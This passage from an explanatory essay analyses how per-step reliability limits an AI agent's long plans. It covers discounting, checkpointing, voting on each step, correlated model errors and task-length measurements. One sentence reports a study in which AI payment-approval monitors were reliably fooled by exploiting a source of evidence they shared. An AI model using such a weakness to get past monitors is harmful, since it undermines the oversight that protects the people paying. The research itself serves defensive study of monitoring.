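The agent can also use the formula to learn from its progress. After it survives s steps, its uncertainty about the hazard is still a gamma distribution with the same α, but the scale has fallen from θ to θ/(1 + θs). In the example, the expected hazard halves after 20 successful steps. The estimate falls because the agent has more information, while its actual hazard stays the same. Pooled results from many agents can show a falling hazard for a related reason. The less reliable agents fail early, which leaves the more reliable ones in the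 sample.

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's theory makes a surviving agent more patient, whereas some well-known human behaviour shows the opposite. In February, most people would rather do seven hours of tax paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as April approaches they tend to postpone it. Under the theory, they should become more determined to do it early. Dasgupta and Maskin explain such reversals by uncertainty about when a payoff will arrive. A bird may wait for blackberries partly because they might ripen early. As time passes and they don't, early ripening becomes less likely, and the smaller but nearer raspberries start to look better.

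A planner that is unsure only of its hazard therefore has no reason to abandon a long plan halfway because a quick reward now looks better. If it reapplies the original hyperbolic curve from each new starting point, it ignores what it has learned by surviving and may reverse its choices when it shouldn't.

Fedus and colleagues tested the theory in Pathworld, a simple simulated world where an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. In each run, the simulation draws a hidden hazard from a gamma distribution with α = 1 and a mean of 0.05. Under the hyperbolic formula, paths 4 and 5, with 16 and 25 steps, tie for the highest expected reward. An agent that treats the mean hazard as certain would choose path 3, which has nine steps.

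They trained agents with discounting in a safe version of this world, then compared the agents' value estimates with the true values under risk. The hyperbolic agent had an average squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single discount factor had errors from 0.566 to 2.809, and the one with a factor of 0.975 misestimated the paths' values even though it picked the best path. When the hidden hazard came from a uniform distribution that didn't match the hyperbolic agent's discounting, that agent's error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 of the best single-factor agent.

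An agent that used hyperbolic discounting outperformed a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 sampled Atari games. This is weaker evidence for the theory, because Fedus and colleagues also found that learning values over several horizons often helps regardless of how the agent discounts.

### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

Even an agent that never fails a step can have a reason to plan less far ahead. If its model of the world contains errors, a plan that looks excellent 50 steps ahead may only look that way because the errors happen to inflate its estimated value.

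Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, study agents that learn a model from limited data and then follow the policy that would be best if the model were exactly right. They use two discount factors. The evaluation factor is part of the goal and determines how good a policy is. The planning factor is a setting the agent uses when searching for a policy, and it can be smaller. They measure the planning loss, which is the difference in real-world value between the best possible policy and the agent's policy, calculated with the evaluation factor.

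A smaller planning factor helps because it limits the number of policies the agent might choose. At zero, the agent considers only immediate rewards, so if there are no ties, only one policy can be best, whatever the agent believes about how its actions change the world. As the factor approaches one, almost any policy can be best under some belief. When the agent has little data, its choice among so many policies depends partly on noise. This is overfitting, the same problem that occurs when a complicated curve follows the random errors in a small set of measurements.

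Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the planning horizon in steps and H* the same quantity for the evaluation factor. If each reward lies between 0 and R, the agent knows the rewards, and it has m observations of each action in each state, their bound is

planning loss ≤ R × (H* − H + 2cH²), where c = √(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / 2m).

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be best at that planning factor, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The difference H* − H is the loss from looking less far ahead than the goal requires. The term 2cH² is the loss from relying on a flawed model, which grows with the square of the horizon.

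Replacing Π with the number of all policies keeps the bound valid and makes c independent of H. The bound is then lowest at H = 1/(4c). Since c is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data doubles this horizon.

The bound is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice. For a world with 10 states, two actions and H* = 100, with 1,000 observations of every action in every state and 95% confidence, it puts the best horizon at about three steps. At that horizon it guarantees a loss of at most 98.5R, but no policy can lose more than 100R anyway. The bound still gives a reason to expect the best horizon to lengthen with more data, which experiments can test.

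Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, with an evaluation factor of 0.99. The agents learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random actions. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed between 0.4 and 0.65. Almost all of the individual worlds showed the same upward trend.

The same pattern appeared in a planning program that had an accurate model but could sample only some of the possible futures. The program did best at an intermediate search depth, which increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. No fixed planning factor was best for every amount of data, but choosing the factor by testing policies on held-out data came close to the best fixed choice each time.

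A model may be accurate in familiar situations and poor elsewhere, so a single planning horizon for every situation may be too crude. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how model errors accumulate around each state and sets the planning horizon there accordingly. In its experiments, agents using this method learned more efficiently than agents that used a model without adjusting the horizon, and more efficiently than agents that used no model.

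### Whether a shorter horizon changes the goal

One objection to treating all this as discounting is that a smaller planning factor only shortens the search and leaves the goal unchanged. This is correct for the agents that Jiang and colleagues studied. Their evaluation factor stays at 0.99 throughout, and with a poor model, they pursue the same goal better by searching less far ahead.

The agent's behaviour can still change completely. Under a goal with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps away has 61% of the weight of an immediate one. In a search with a factor of 0.6, it has about eight trillionths of that weight, so the agent will almost never choose a plan for the sake of that reward. The agent may still reach the reward by repeatedly planning and acting a few steps at a time, but only if nearer rewards lead in the same direction.

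The objection does matter for predicting what happens when the agent improves. With more data, the best horizon lengthens, and the agent may start to pursue distant rewards it used to ignore, even though its goal hasn't changed. Higher reliability can have the same effect on an agent that was avoiding long plans because it expected to fail. Passing up a distant reward therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent places little value on it.

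## Modular plans that keep finished work

The 50-step plan in the earlier examples loses everything when one step fails. A modular plan limits the loss by dividing the work into parts and keeping the result of each finished part. If the parts have ten steps each, a failure at step 34 sends the agent back to step 31 instead of step 1. As long as the agent can keep trying, it eventually finishes, so after a failure it has to repeat some steps but can still get the prize.

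### The cost of starting again

An agent that starts over after every failure is simply repeating the plan until it works, so its expected total is the number of steps per success from the earlier discussion of cost. In a slightly shorter form, this restart formula is

(p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p).

If the agent cuts the plan into n/m parts of length m and keeps each finished part, the total becomes

(n/m) × (p⁻ᵐ − 1)/(1 − p).

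The work is now proportional to the plan's length n. It still grows exponentially with m, but the planner can choose m.

At p = 0.95, dividing the 50-step plan into five 10-step parts reduces the expected work from 240 steps to 67. This raises the return on the plan, which is worth 100, from 0.42 to 1.49 per step. The agent should now repeat it instead of the 10-step plan worth 10, which earns 0.75 per step.

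### Simon's watchmakers

Simon (1962) illustrated the advantage in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 pieces and are often interrupted by customers telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies of ten items each (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption loses him only the assembly he is working on.

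Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a piece, so p = 0.99. The restart formula gives 2,316,257 steps for Tempus. Hora needs 10.57 steps per assembly, or about 1,174 for the whole watch. Tempus therefore takes about 1,970 times as long.

Simon's own answer was about 4,000 times. He multiplied three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every one that Tempus completes.
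- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 steps and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly.

In *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, teaching notes on Simon's article for computing students at MIT, Saltzer (1996) traces the mistake to the second ratio. Simon counted the work lost per interruption, but most of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps. Over all attempts, interrupted or not, Tempus averages 100 steps per attempt and Hora 9.6. That makes the ratio about 10.5, and the corrected product agrees with the restart formula. Saltzer credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with spotting the error and Tom Leighton with the right method.

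Simon used the parable to argue that complex forms can evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms. He warned readers not to take the numerical estimate seriously for evolution. The error doesn't weaken his argument, since a factor of 2,000 supports it as well as a factor of 4,000.

### How often to save

If saving were free, the agent should save after every step. It rarely is free, because the agent has to record its work and check that it is right. Suppose this takes c steps for each finished part and never fails. For a small failure rate, the expected work per step of the plan is approximately

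1 + m(1 − p)/2 + c/m.

The second term is the work the agent repeats after failures, which on average strike halfway through a part. The third is the cost of saving, spread over the part. Setting the slope to zero gives (1 − p)/2 = c/m², so the best length is

m = √(2c/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.99 and c = 2, that is 20 steps. The table shows the exact expected totals for a plan of 1,000 steps.

| Length of each part | Total if saving is free | Total if saving takes 2 steps |
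|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 3,010 |
| 5 | 1,031 | 1,431 |
| 10 | 1,057 | 1,257 |
| 20 | 1,113 | 1,213 |
| 50 | 1,306 | 1,346 |
| 100 | 1,732 | 1,752 |
| 1,000 | 2,316,257 | 2,316,259 |

A rough guess at p is good enough, because anything from 10 to 40 steps comes within about 6% of the minimum. Hora's groups are also a sensible size. Each finished group adds one extra step, because he has to fit it into the next one, and with c = 1 the formula gives a best group size of about 14.

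The square-root rule comes from computer operations. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, asked how often a long job should save a checkpoint, a record from which it can restart after a crash. His answer was an interval of √(2TₛT_f), where Tₛ is the time a save takes and T_f is the average time between failures. In the step version, c replaces Tₛ and 1/(1 − p) replaces T_f. Young applied the formula to an IBM machine with about 14.7 hours between failures and 15-second saves, and got 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and engineers have used the formula ever since.

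Young assumed that the operator notices a failure as soon as it happens. An agent that finds out only when it checks a finished part loses the whole part at each failure, rather than half of it on average. It also has to run the check on every attempt. The same kind of approximation gives a best part length of √(c/(1 − p)), or about 14 steps in the example, so parts should be shorter when failures are detected late.

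### Splitting puzzles into single moves

Splitting a task into parts can also raise p, since some language models make more mistakes when they can see their earlier errors. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested in *LEAD* how much it helps to hide a model's earlier steps from it.

The tests used two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding or jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt contained the winning strategy and the models had no tools, so the tests measured whether the models could carry out a plan they already had.

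Each model tried three methods: writing the whole solution at once, working in stretches and restarting from its latest position, and making each move in a separate call that included only the current position. The single-move method was generally the most reliable, although GPT-5.2 did better working in stretches on harder puzzles.

The single-move method lacks Hora's main advantage, which is that he can tell when an assembly has fallen apart. The model's description of the new position becomes the start of the next call whether or not it is right, so one error is enough to ruin the run. On Checkers Jumping with 11 pieces a side, which takes 143 moves, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 14% of runs. If every move were equally risky, it would succeed in about 10% of runs at the next size up, which takes 168 moves, but it never did. With 50 runs per size, this is only weak evidence against equal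 risks, but Pushkin and Abbé also measured each move separately.

Most moves had an error rate near zero, but a few had rates above one half. On its hardest moves, o4-mini tended to drop a red piece when copying a long row of red ones, and GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. The hard moves mostly differed between models. Taking a majority vote among repeated answers raised o4-mini's success rate to 76% with 11 pieces but only to 16% with 12, because when a model usually makes the same mistake on a move, the majority answer is wrong.

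Lookahead-Enhanced Atomic Decomposition (LEAD) first samples several independent answers for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and LEAD chooses the move best supported by the overlapping predictions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved 100% of puzzles with 11 pieces, 56% with 12 and 76% with 13. The higher success rate on the 13-piece puzzles, which are the longest, makes sense if a few moves decide the result, but would be odd if risk simply accumulated with length.

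At 12 pieces, LEAD used an average of 5.6 million tokens per solution, against 1.3 million for voting. If these averages are the tokens used per attempt, dividing by the success rates gives about 10.0 million tokens per success for LEAD and 7.9 million for voting. A user who can recognise a correct solution and try again would therefore use fewer tokens on average with voting at that size.

Where the planner divides the plan also matters. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move with 15 pieces right half the time when it started from the position just before that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier and worked forward. Dividing the plan just before a difficult step saves the most work if that step fails, but for this model it also made the step more likely to fail.

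The restart formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. Hard steps can break that assumption, because an agent that always makes the same mistake in the same position gains nothing from trying again. If one part in 20 contains such a step, a plan of 50 parts has only an 8% chance of ever being finished, even with short parts and unlimited retries. The agent needs a different way to get past those steps.

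### Errors that survive the save

Saving work can also preserve a mistake. In computer engineering, a silent error is a fault that corrupts data without stopping the program. If the machine saves its state before anyone notices the error, the latest checkpoint contains the corrupted data. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) analyse two remedies in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*.

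The first remedy is to keep several old checkpoints and return to the last good one. If there is room for all of them, a delay in noticing errors leaves Young's interval roughly unchanged, because the delay adds the same lost time to every error however often the machine saves. If there is room for only a few, an error can go unnoticed until every good checkpoint has been overwritten, and the job then has to start from scratch. Finding the last good checkpoint also requires knowing when the error happened, which is often unknown. The second remedy is to verify the work immediately before saving, which guarantees a correct checkpoint if the verification catches every error.

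An agent's checks are unlikely to be perfect, and the errors they miss compound across parts just as failures compound across steps, so a long modular plan depends heavily on how good its checks are. In the 1,000-step plan with 50 parts of 20 steps and p = 0.99, an attempt at a part contains an error 18% of the time. If the check catches 90% of faulty parts and the agent redoes those, the finished plan has only a 33% chance of containing no hidden error. A check that catches 99% raises this to 89%.

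Wang and colleagues found that faults in AI agents' work often go unnoticed for a long time. In the 95 failed runs they studied, the first fault typically appeared 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, but the agents mostly did not act on it. Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough to recover in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

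These figures come from standard records that a language model, Anthropic's Claude, filled in after reading each run. They cover only failed runs, so they leave out any in which restoring saved work let the agent succeed. But they give a reason to doubt that saving more often would fix most of these failures.

Restoring an agent's files and memory doesn't reverse what it has done to the outside world. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that agents restored from a checkpoint can repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. Some failures are also absorbing, meaning that the plan can't recover from them even with a checkpoint. If one failure in ten is absorbing, a plan of 1,000 steps with a per-step success rate of p = 0.99 has only about a 36% chance of ever finishing, even if the agent saves its progress after every step.

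### Dependent parts and late payoffs

The formula for modular plans also assumes that finished parts stay finished. A programmer who rewrites one part of a program may have to change another part that relies on it. Suppose every failed attempt at a part also spoils the part before it. With 20-step parts at p = 0.99, an attempt succeeds 82% of the time, and the agent needs about 1.6 attempts per part instead of 1.2. With parts longer than 68 steps, attempts fail more often than they succeed. The agent then tends to lose parts faster than it finishes them, and the expected work again grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

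A planner can avoid this by dividing the work where the parts interact least, but such places may be hard to find. Saltzer's notes list this difficulty among the drawbacks that Simon left out, along with the extra components that a system built from parts may need.

If the burglar could bank his loot after every job, getting caught would cost him only the latest haul. Other goals, such as building a bridge, divide easily into parts but have little value until the last part is done. Saving progress on such a goal helps only if the builder has time and money to redo what fails. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, an agent with only 50 attempts to complete a 50-step plan has a 7.7% chance of finishing whether it saves or not, because a single failure leaves it one attempt short. Five spare attempts raise that chance to 94% if the agent saves after every completed step and saving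 uses no attempts.

### Fresh agents and falling hazards

A modular plan may be more likely to fail if it gives each part to a fresh agent. An agent that has completed the early stages of a task may understand it better and so be less likely to fail later. If the risk of failure per step does fall during a run, replacing the agent at every boundary means starting each part at the highest risk.

Suppose an agent completes half of all tasks that would take a person 10 hours, and its chance of completing a t-hour task is exp(−(t/s)^κ). The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ = 1 and falls during the run if κ is smaller. With κ = 0.7, one agent working continuously completes a 40-hour task 16% of the time. If the task is split into four 10-hour parts, each given to a fresh agent, all four succeed only 6% of the time.

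This comparison allows each fresh agent a single attempt, which leaves out the main benefit of a modular plan. If finished parts are kept and failed ones can go to another agent, each part takes two attempts on average, for a total of 80 hours. The agent that does the whole task needs about 6.2 attempts at 40 hours each, or 249 hours. Both totals assume failures show up only at the end of an attempt. If they show up immediately, the totals are about 54 and 96 hours.

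With late detection, the modular plan never takes longer on average, however the hazard rate changes over time. Let S(t) be the chance of completing t hours of work without failure. Repeating a whole task of length L until it succeeds takes L/S(L) hours on average, while repeating each part of length m until it succeeds takes L/S(m) hours in total. S(m) is at least as large as S(L) because an agent must get through the first m hours to complete the whole task.

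This result leaves out the time a new agent needs to learn what the last one did. In the example, that handover would have to add about 21 hours to every attempt for the continuing agent to do better. The proof also assumes that a later part is no riskier for a newcomer than the opening hours of the task, which may be false if the work depends on experience gained along the way. The objection is correct when each part gets only one attempt.

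It is also unclear whether the hazard falls within runs at all. Agents' success rates decline more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts, but Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant or rising within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and some results point towards a rising one. These findings rest on assumptions that the data can't verify.

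## Robust plans that can absorb errors

Saving finished work helps an agent that has time to redo failed steps, but an agent with a deadline or a single attempt needs a robust plan, one that can still succeed after some steps go wrong. Such a plan may let the agent repair an error, switch to another route, or collect several answers before committing to one.

### Detecting and repairing errors

Suppose the agent repairs a share d of its errors before they do any harm. A step then ruins the plan only if it goes wrong and the agent doesn't repair it, so the chance of getting past each step is

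1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

At p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, this is 0.99. The completion probability of a 50-step plan rises from about 0.08 to 0.61.

This formula assumes that the agent repairs an error at once or not at all. In practice an error can sit unnoticed for many steps, and Wang and colleagues describe a model that allows for this. A run is always in one of three states: clean, contaminated (it contains an error that could still be repaired) or failed. At each step:

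- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails for good with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

They set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 and follow the run for 100 steps. The chance of finishing without failing is about 0.1 with no recovery (r = 0) and about 0.6 with r = 0.25. They conclude that long-run survival in the model depends mainly on the recovery rate, r, which depends on how quickly the agent detects errors.

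The reason is that every contamination eventually ends in repair or failure, and the share that ends in failure is b/(r + b). That share is 100% without recovery and one in six at r = 0.25. Preventing errors also matters. Starting from r = 0.25, doubling the recovery rate raises survival at 100 steps from 0.64 to 0.77, while halving q raises it to 0.79. These values of q, r and b are illustrative, and nobody has fitted them to an agent.

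The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied can't be used to estimate r either, because the sample leaves out every run that recovered and succeeded. In 34 of the 95 runs, someone or something responded to a problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Agents in some of the failed runs did repair one genuine error before a different one caused the run to fail.

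Experiments that deliberately plant errors are more informative. According to Wang and colleagues, Kraishan (2026) gave agents faulty tools and found that they flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. If an agent repaired everything it flagged, a 50-step plan at p = 0.95 would have an 80% chance of completion if its errors came with explicit messages, and 35% if they appeared as plausible wrong values. But the agent still has to fix the errors it notices, and many of the new plans in the failed runs kept the false belief that had caused the problem.

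### Alternative routes

On a bad day, a wedding guest might have three ways to reach the church: a train, a coach and a lift from a cousin, each with a 30% chance of getting her there on time. If the three succeed or fail independently and she can use any of them, all three fail with probability 0.7³, or 0.343, so she has about a 66% chance of arriving. For j independent routes that each succeed with probability P, the chance that at least one works is

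1 − (1 − P)ʲ.

Each extra route adds less to the guest's chance of success than the one before, and she would need seven routes for a 90% chance. If she can try them in turn, she stops at the first success, so with three routes she makes 2.19 attempts on average. This works only if a failed attempt leaves her time for the next one.

Long plans benefit much more from a backup for each step than from a backup of the whole plan. For the earlier 50-step plan at p = 0.95, two separate copies give only a 15% chance that at least one succeeds. If the agent instead has two independent ways of doing each step and can use whichever works, every step succeeds with probability 0.9975 and the plan succeeds 88% of the time. Both arrangements provide 100 steps in all, but with a backup for each step, an error uses up one spare step instead of wasting an entire copy of the plan.

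A second communication path can sometimes protect information from errors. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Jinhao Zhou and colleagues (2026) that corrupted messages between AI agents. Groups whose agents could all communicate directly still succeeded 53% of the time, because the right information could arrive another way, compared with about 3% for groups arranged in a chain or a hierarchy.

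### Voting on each step

An agent that can't check an answer can ask for it several times and compare the results. One rule is to keep sampling until one answer leads every other by k votes. Suppose the samples are independent, and each gives the correct answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer otherwise.

Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k correct ones, and its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins by k instead, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. The same ratio therefore holds between the total chance of a correct result and the total chance of a wrong one. Since one of the two eventually wins, the accuracy of the vote is

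p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

At p = 0.95, the odds that a single sample is right are 19 to 1. The odds that an answer with a three-vote lead is right are 19³ to 1, or 6,859 to 1. With voting this way at every step, a 1,000-step plan that would almost certainly fail without voting succeeds about 86% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Accuracy per step | Completion of 1,000 steps | Average answers per step |
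|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | effectively 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 99.72% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 3 | 99.985% | 86.4% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 99.9992% | 99.2% | 4.4 |

Raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate by about 19 but adds only about 1.1 answers per step. The lead therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the plan's length. For a 90% chance of completion, a plan of 1,000 steps needs a lead of four votes, and a plan of a million steps needs a lead of six.

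When p is below 0.5, a larger lead lowers accuracy. If a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake on it, a lead of three lowers its accuracy there to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. With a lead of three, one such step in the 1,000-step plan reduces the chance of completion from 86% to 20%.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues used this voting rule on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for each move in a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the required format. The system completed every move without an error.

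The voting formula makes this less surprising. If, for example, 1 in 1,000 answers were wrong, the model would have about a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle with a required lead of two votes, and about a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues sampled 10,000 moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times, so its errors looked close to independent.

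A few moves were much harder than the rest. One took 18 votes to settle, which would be practically impossible if every answer to it had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped with moves like this. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and when Meyerson and colleagues kept the long or badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than would be expected if errors were independent.

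The estimated total cost of the method grows in proportion to n × ln n for a plan of n steps, because the number of votes needed at each step grows with ln n. Since the votes on a step can run at the same time, the time taken grows only in proportion to n. These results depend on voting after every step. If each call covers several steps, the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call, because long answers rarely match exactly.

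Meyerson and colleagues supplied nearly all of the plan in advance. They defined the steps, and every prompt included the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the smallest disk had not just moved, the model had to move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out instructions, separately from whether it can think of a strategy. They also knew the correct move at every step, which let them measure p and choose the model and the lead before paying for the full run.

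The result is strong evidence that voting can make a very long chain of simple, well-defined steps reliable, but much weaker evidence about plans whose steps the agent has to work out for itself. In a preliminary test of such planning, the system also voted on how to divide multiplication problems into parts. It solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, a multiplication problem has a single correct answer that separate samples can match exactly, and a step like "persuade the supplier to wait" has no such answer.

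The method is also less reliable on harder steps, such as the Checkers Jumping moves on which voting failed. Pushkin and Abbé found that o4-mini's error rate on the Tower of Hanoi was at most 8% for any move with up to 12 disks. They doubt that discarding suspicious responses would catch the errors in Checkers Jumping, since a model can be confidently wrong in a short, well-formatted answer.

### Shared causes of error

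All three calculations assume that errors are at least partly independent. If a snowstorm closes both the road and the railway, the guest's three routes fail together. The table shows the extreme case, where one cause decides the outcome of every route, every vote is the same, and a checker makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks.

| Plan | As calculated above | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
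| 50 steps, 80% of errors repaired | 61% | 8% |
| Three routes with a 30% chance each | 66% | 30% |
| 1,000 steps, each needing a lead of three votes | 86% | effectively 0 |

Even a few shared errors can remove much of the benefit of voting. Suppose that at p = 0.95, 1% of the errors occur on steps that every sample gets wrong in the same way, or one step in 2,000, and the rest are independent. The 1,000-step plan now succeeds 53% of the time instead of 86%, and no number of votes can raise this above 61%. The guest's chances are limited in the same way. If there is a 50% chance that the storm blocks every route, and each route has a 60% chance of working when it doesn't, each route alone works 30% of the time. Three routes together give only a 47% chance, and no number of routes can give more than 50%.

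Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. Better models therefore raise p, but voting may correct fewer of their errors.

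The same study shows that when one model graded another's answers, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting across models. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison understates the value of voting a little, because a user doesn't know which model is best until somebody has marked the answers, but the result is still poor for a method that uses 15 times as many answers.

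Models rarely all agree on a wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers. Even errors this rare matter in a long plan. If they were as common in a plan's steps as in that test, 1,000 steps would include at least one about 44% of the time. Exam questions are probably harder than most steps in a plan, and the models are now old, so this figure only illustrates the scale of the problem.

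Pushkin and Abbé are more optimistic about combining models, because in their puzzle different models mostly struggled with different moves. Both kinds of result may be right, because the puzzle errors were mostly copying slips, while a wrong answer about law can come from a misconception that many models have learned. An agent would need to measure how often its models fail together on its own task before relying on them to correct one another.

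Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question between samples, so that an odd reaction to one wording doesn't affect every vote. Giving the samples different evidence may help more. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Zanolini (2026) of AI monitors that approve payments. Every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule at the same level of safety.

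### Checkers that make mistakes

The value of a second checker depends on how often it misses the errors that the first one missed. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% get past both. In the earlier plan of 50 saved parts, one checker left a 33% chance of finishing with no hidden error. Adding a second raises that chance to 89% if their misses are independent, but only to 57% if the second misses half of what the first missed.

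A checker can also raise false alarms, and an agent that "repairs" a correct step may break it. At p = 0.95, an agent that repairs 80% of its errors has a 61% chance of completing 50 steps, but only a 33% chance if it also spoils 1.25% of its correct steps. If it spoils more than about 4.2% of its correct steps, it would do better without a checker. An agent that makes few errors has to be especially careful, because nearly every step it checks is already right.

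### Steps that cannot be undone

Repair can't help with a step the agent can't undo, such as sending a message or making a payment. If five of the 50 steps can't be undone, repairing 80% of the errors on the other 45 gives a completion probability of 49%, compared with 61% if all 50 were repairable. Voting suits these steps better because the agent collects the votes before it acts. Requiring a three-vote lead on just those five steps would raise the completion probability to about 64% and would take an average of 12 extra answers.

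A lost confirmation can also lead an agent to repeat an irreversible step. Wang and colleagues cite *UndoBench* (2026), a test in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. They also cite a study by Li (2026) in which duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when every request carried a unique key that let the receiving system recognise repeats.

### The price of redundancy

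Voting over several answers for each move uses more tokens per attempt, but it can reduce the tokens used per success. Pushkin and Abbé estimate that o4-mini used 315,000 tokens per solution on Checkers Jumping with 11 pieces a side when it answered each move once, and 970,000 with voting. If those figures are per attempt, voting's higher success rate cut the tokens per success from about 2.3 million to 1.3 million. With 13 pieces a side, voting still tripled the tokens used but produced no successes.

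Token use rises steeply when samples agree on a wrong answer. With 17 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 often gave the same wrong answer in all 17 of the samples that would normally settle a move. Pushkin and Abbé had to draw 70 samples per move before disagreements reliably appeared and triggered their more careful lookahead method. This raised the success rate to 80% but used about 43.5 million tokens per solution, compared with 8.9 million for puzzles one size smaller.

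If an accurate check takes little effort, an agent should use it instead of voting. At p = 0.95, repeating a step until it passes a perfect check takes 1.05 answers on average, while voting until one answer leads by three takes 3.3. When people do the checking, a small difference in reliability can add a lot of work. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's.

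### When a longer robust plan is better

Checks and backup routes usually make a plan longer. If the fragile plan has n_f steps with success probability p_f, the robust plan has n_r steps with probability p_r, and both lead to the same prize, the robust plan is more likely to succeed when

n_r / n_f < ln p_f / ln p_r.

For small failure rates, the right-hand side is roughly the ratio of the two rates. Raising the per-step success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 allows the robust plan to be up to 5.1 times as long. In the earlier example, the careful route is only three times as long as the hurried one, at 30 steps against 10, and it succeeds 74% of the time against 60%.

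The robust plan takes 18 more steps on average and raises the chance of success by 14 percentage points. It therefore has the higher expected value only if the prize plus any penalty for failure exceeds about 128 times the cost of a step. Spare money or time can make it the better choice by making the extra steps easier to accommodate.

Some risks grow with a plan's length no matter what the agent does, and care doesn't protect against them. If a rival has a 1% chance of taking the prize at each step, the careful route succeeds 55% of the time and the hurried one 54%, so the careful route loses nearly all of its advantage.

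The hurried route is better when failure is harmless and the agent can keep trying for new prizes, because it then yields about 2.6 times as much per step.

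## Measured success of AI agents on long tasks

The calculations so far took the per-step success probability, p, as given, but for most real work nobody knows p because nobody has counted the steps. Researchers have instead measured how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) focused on length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

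### How METR estimates a time horizon

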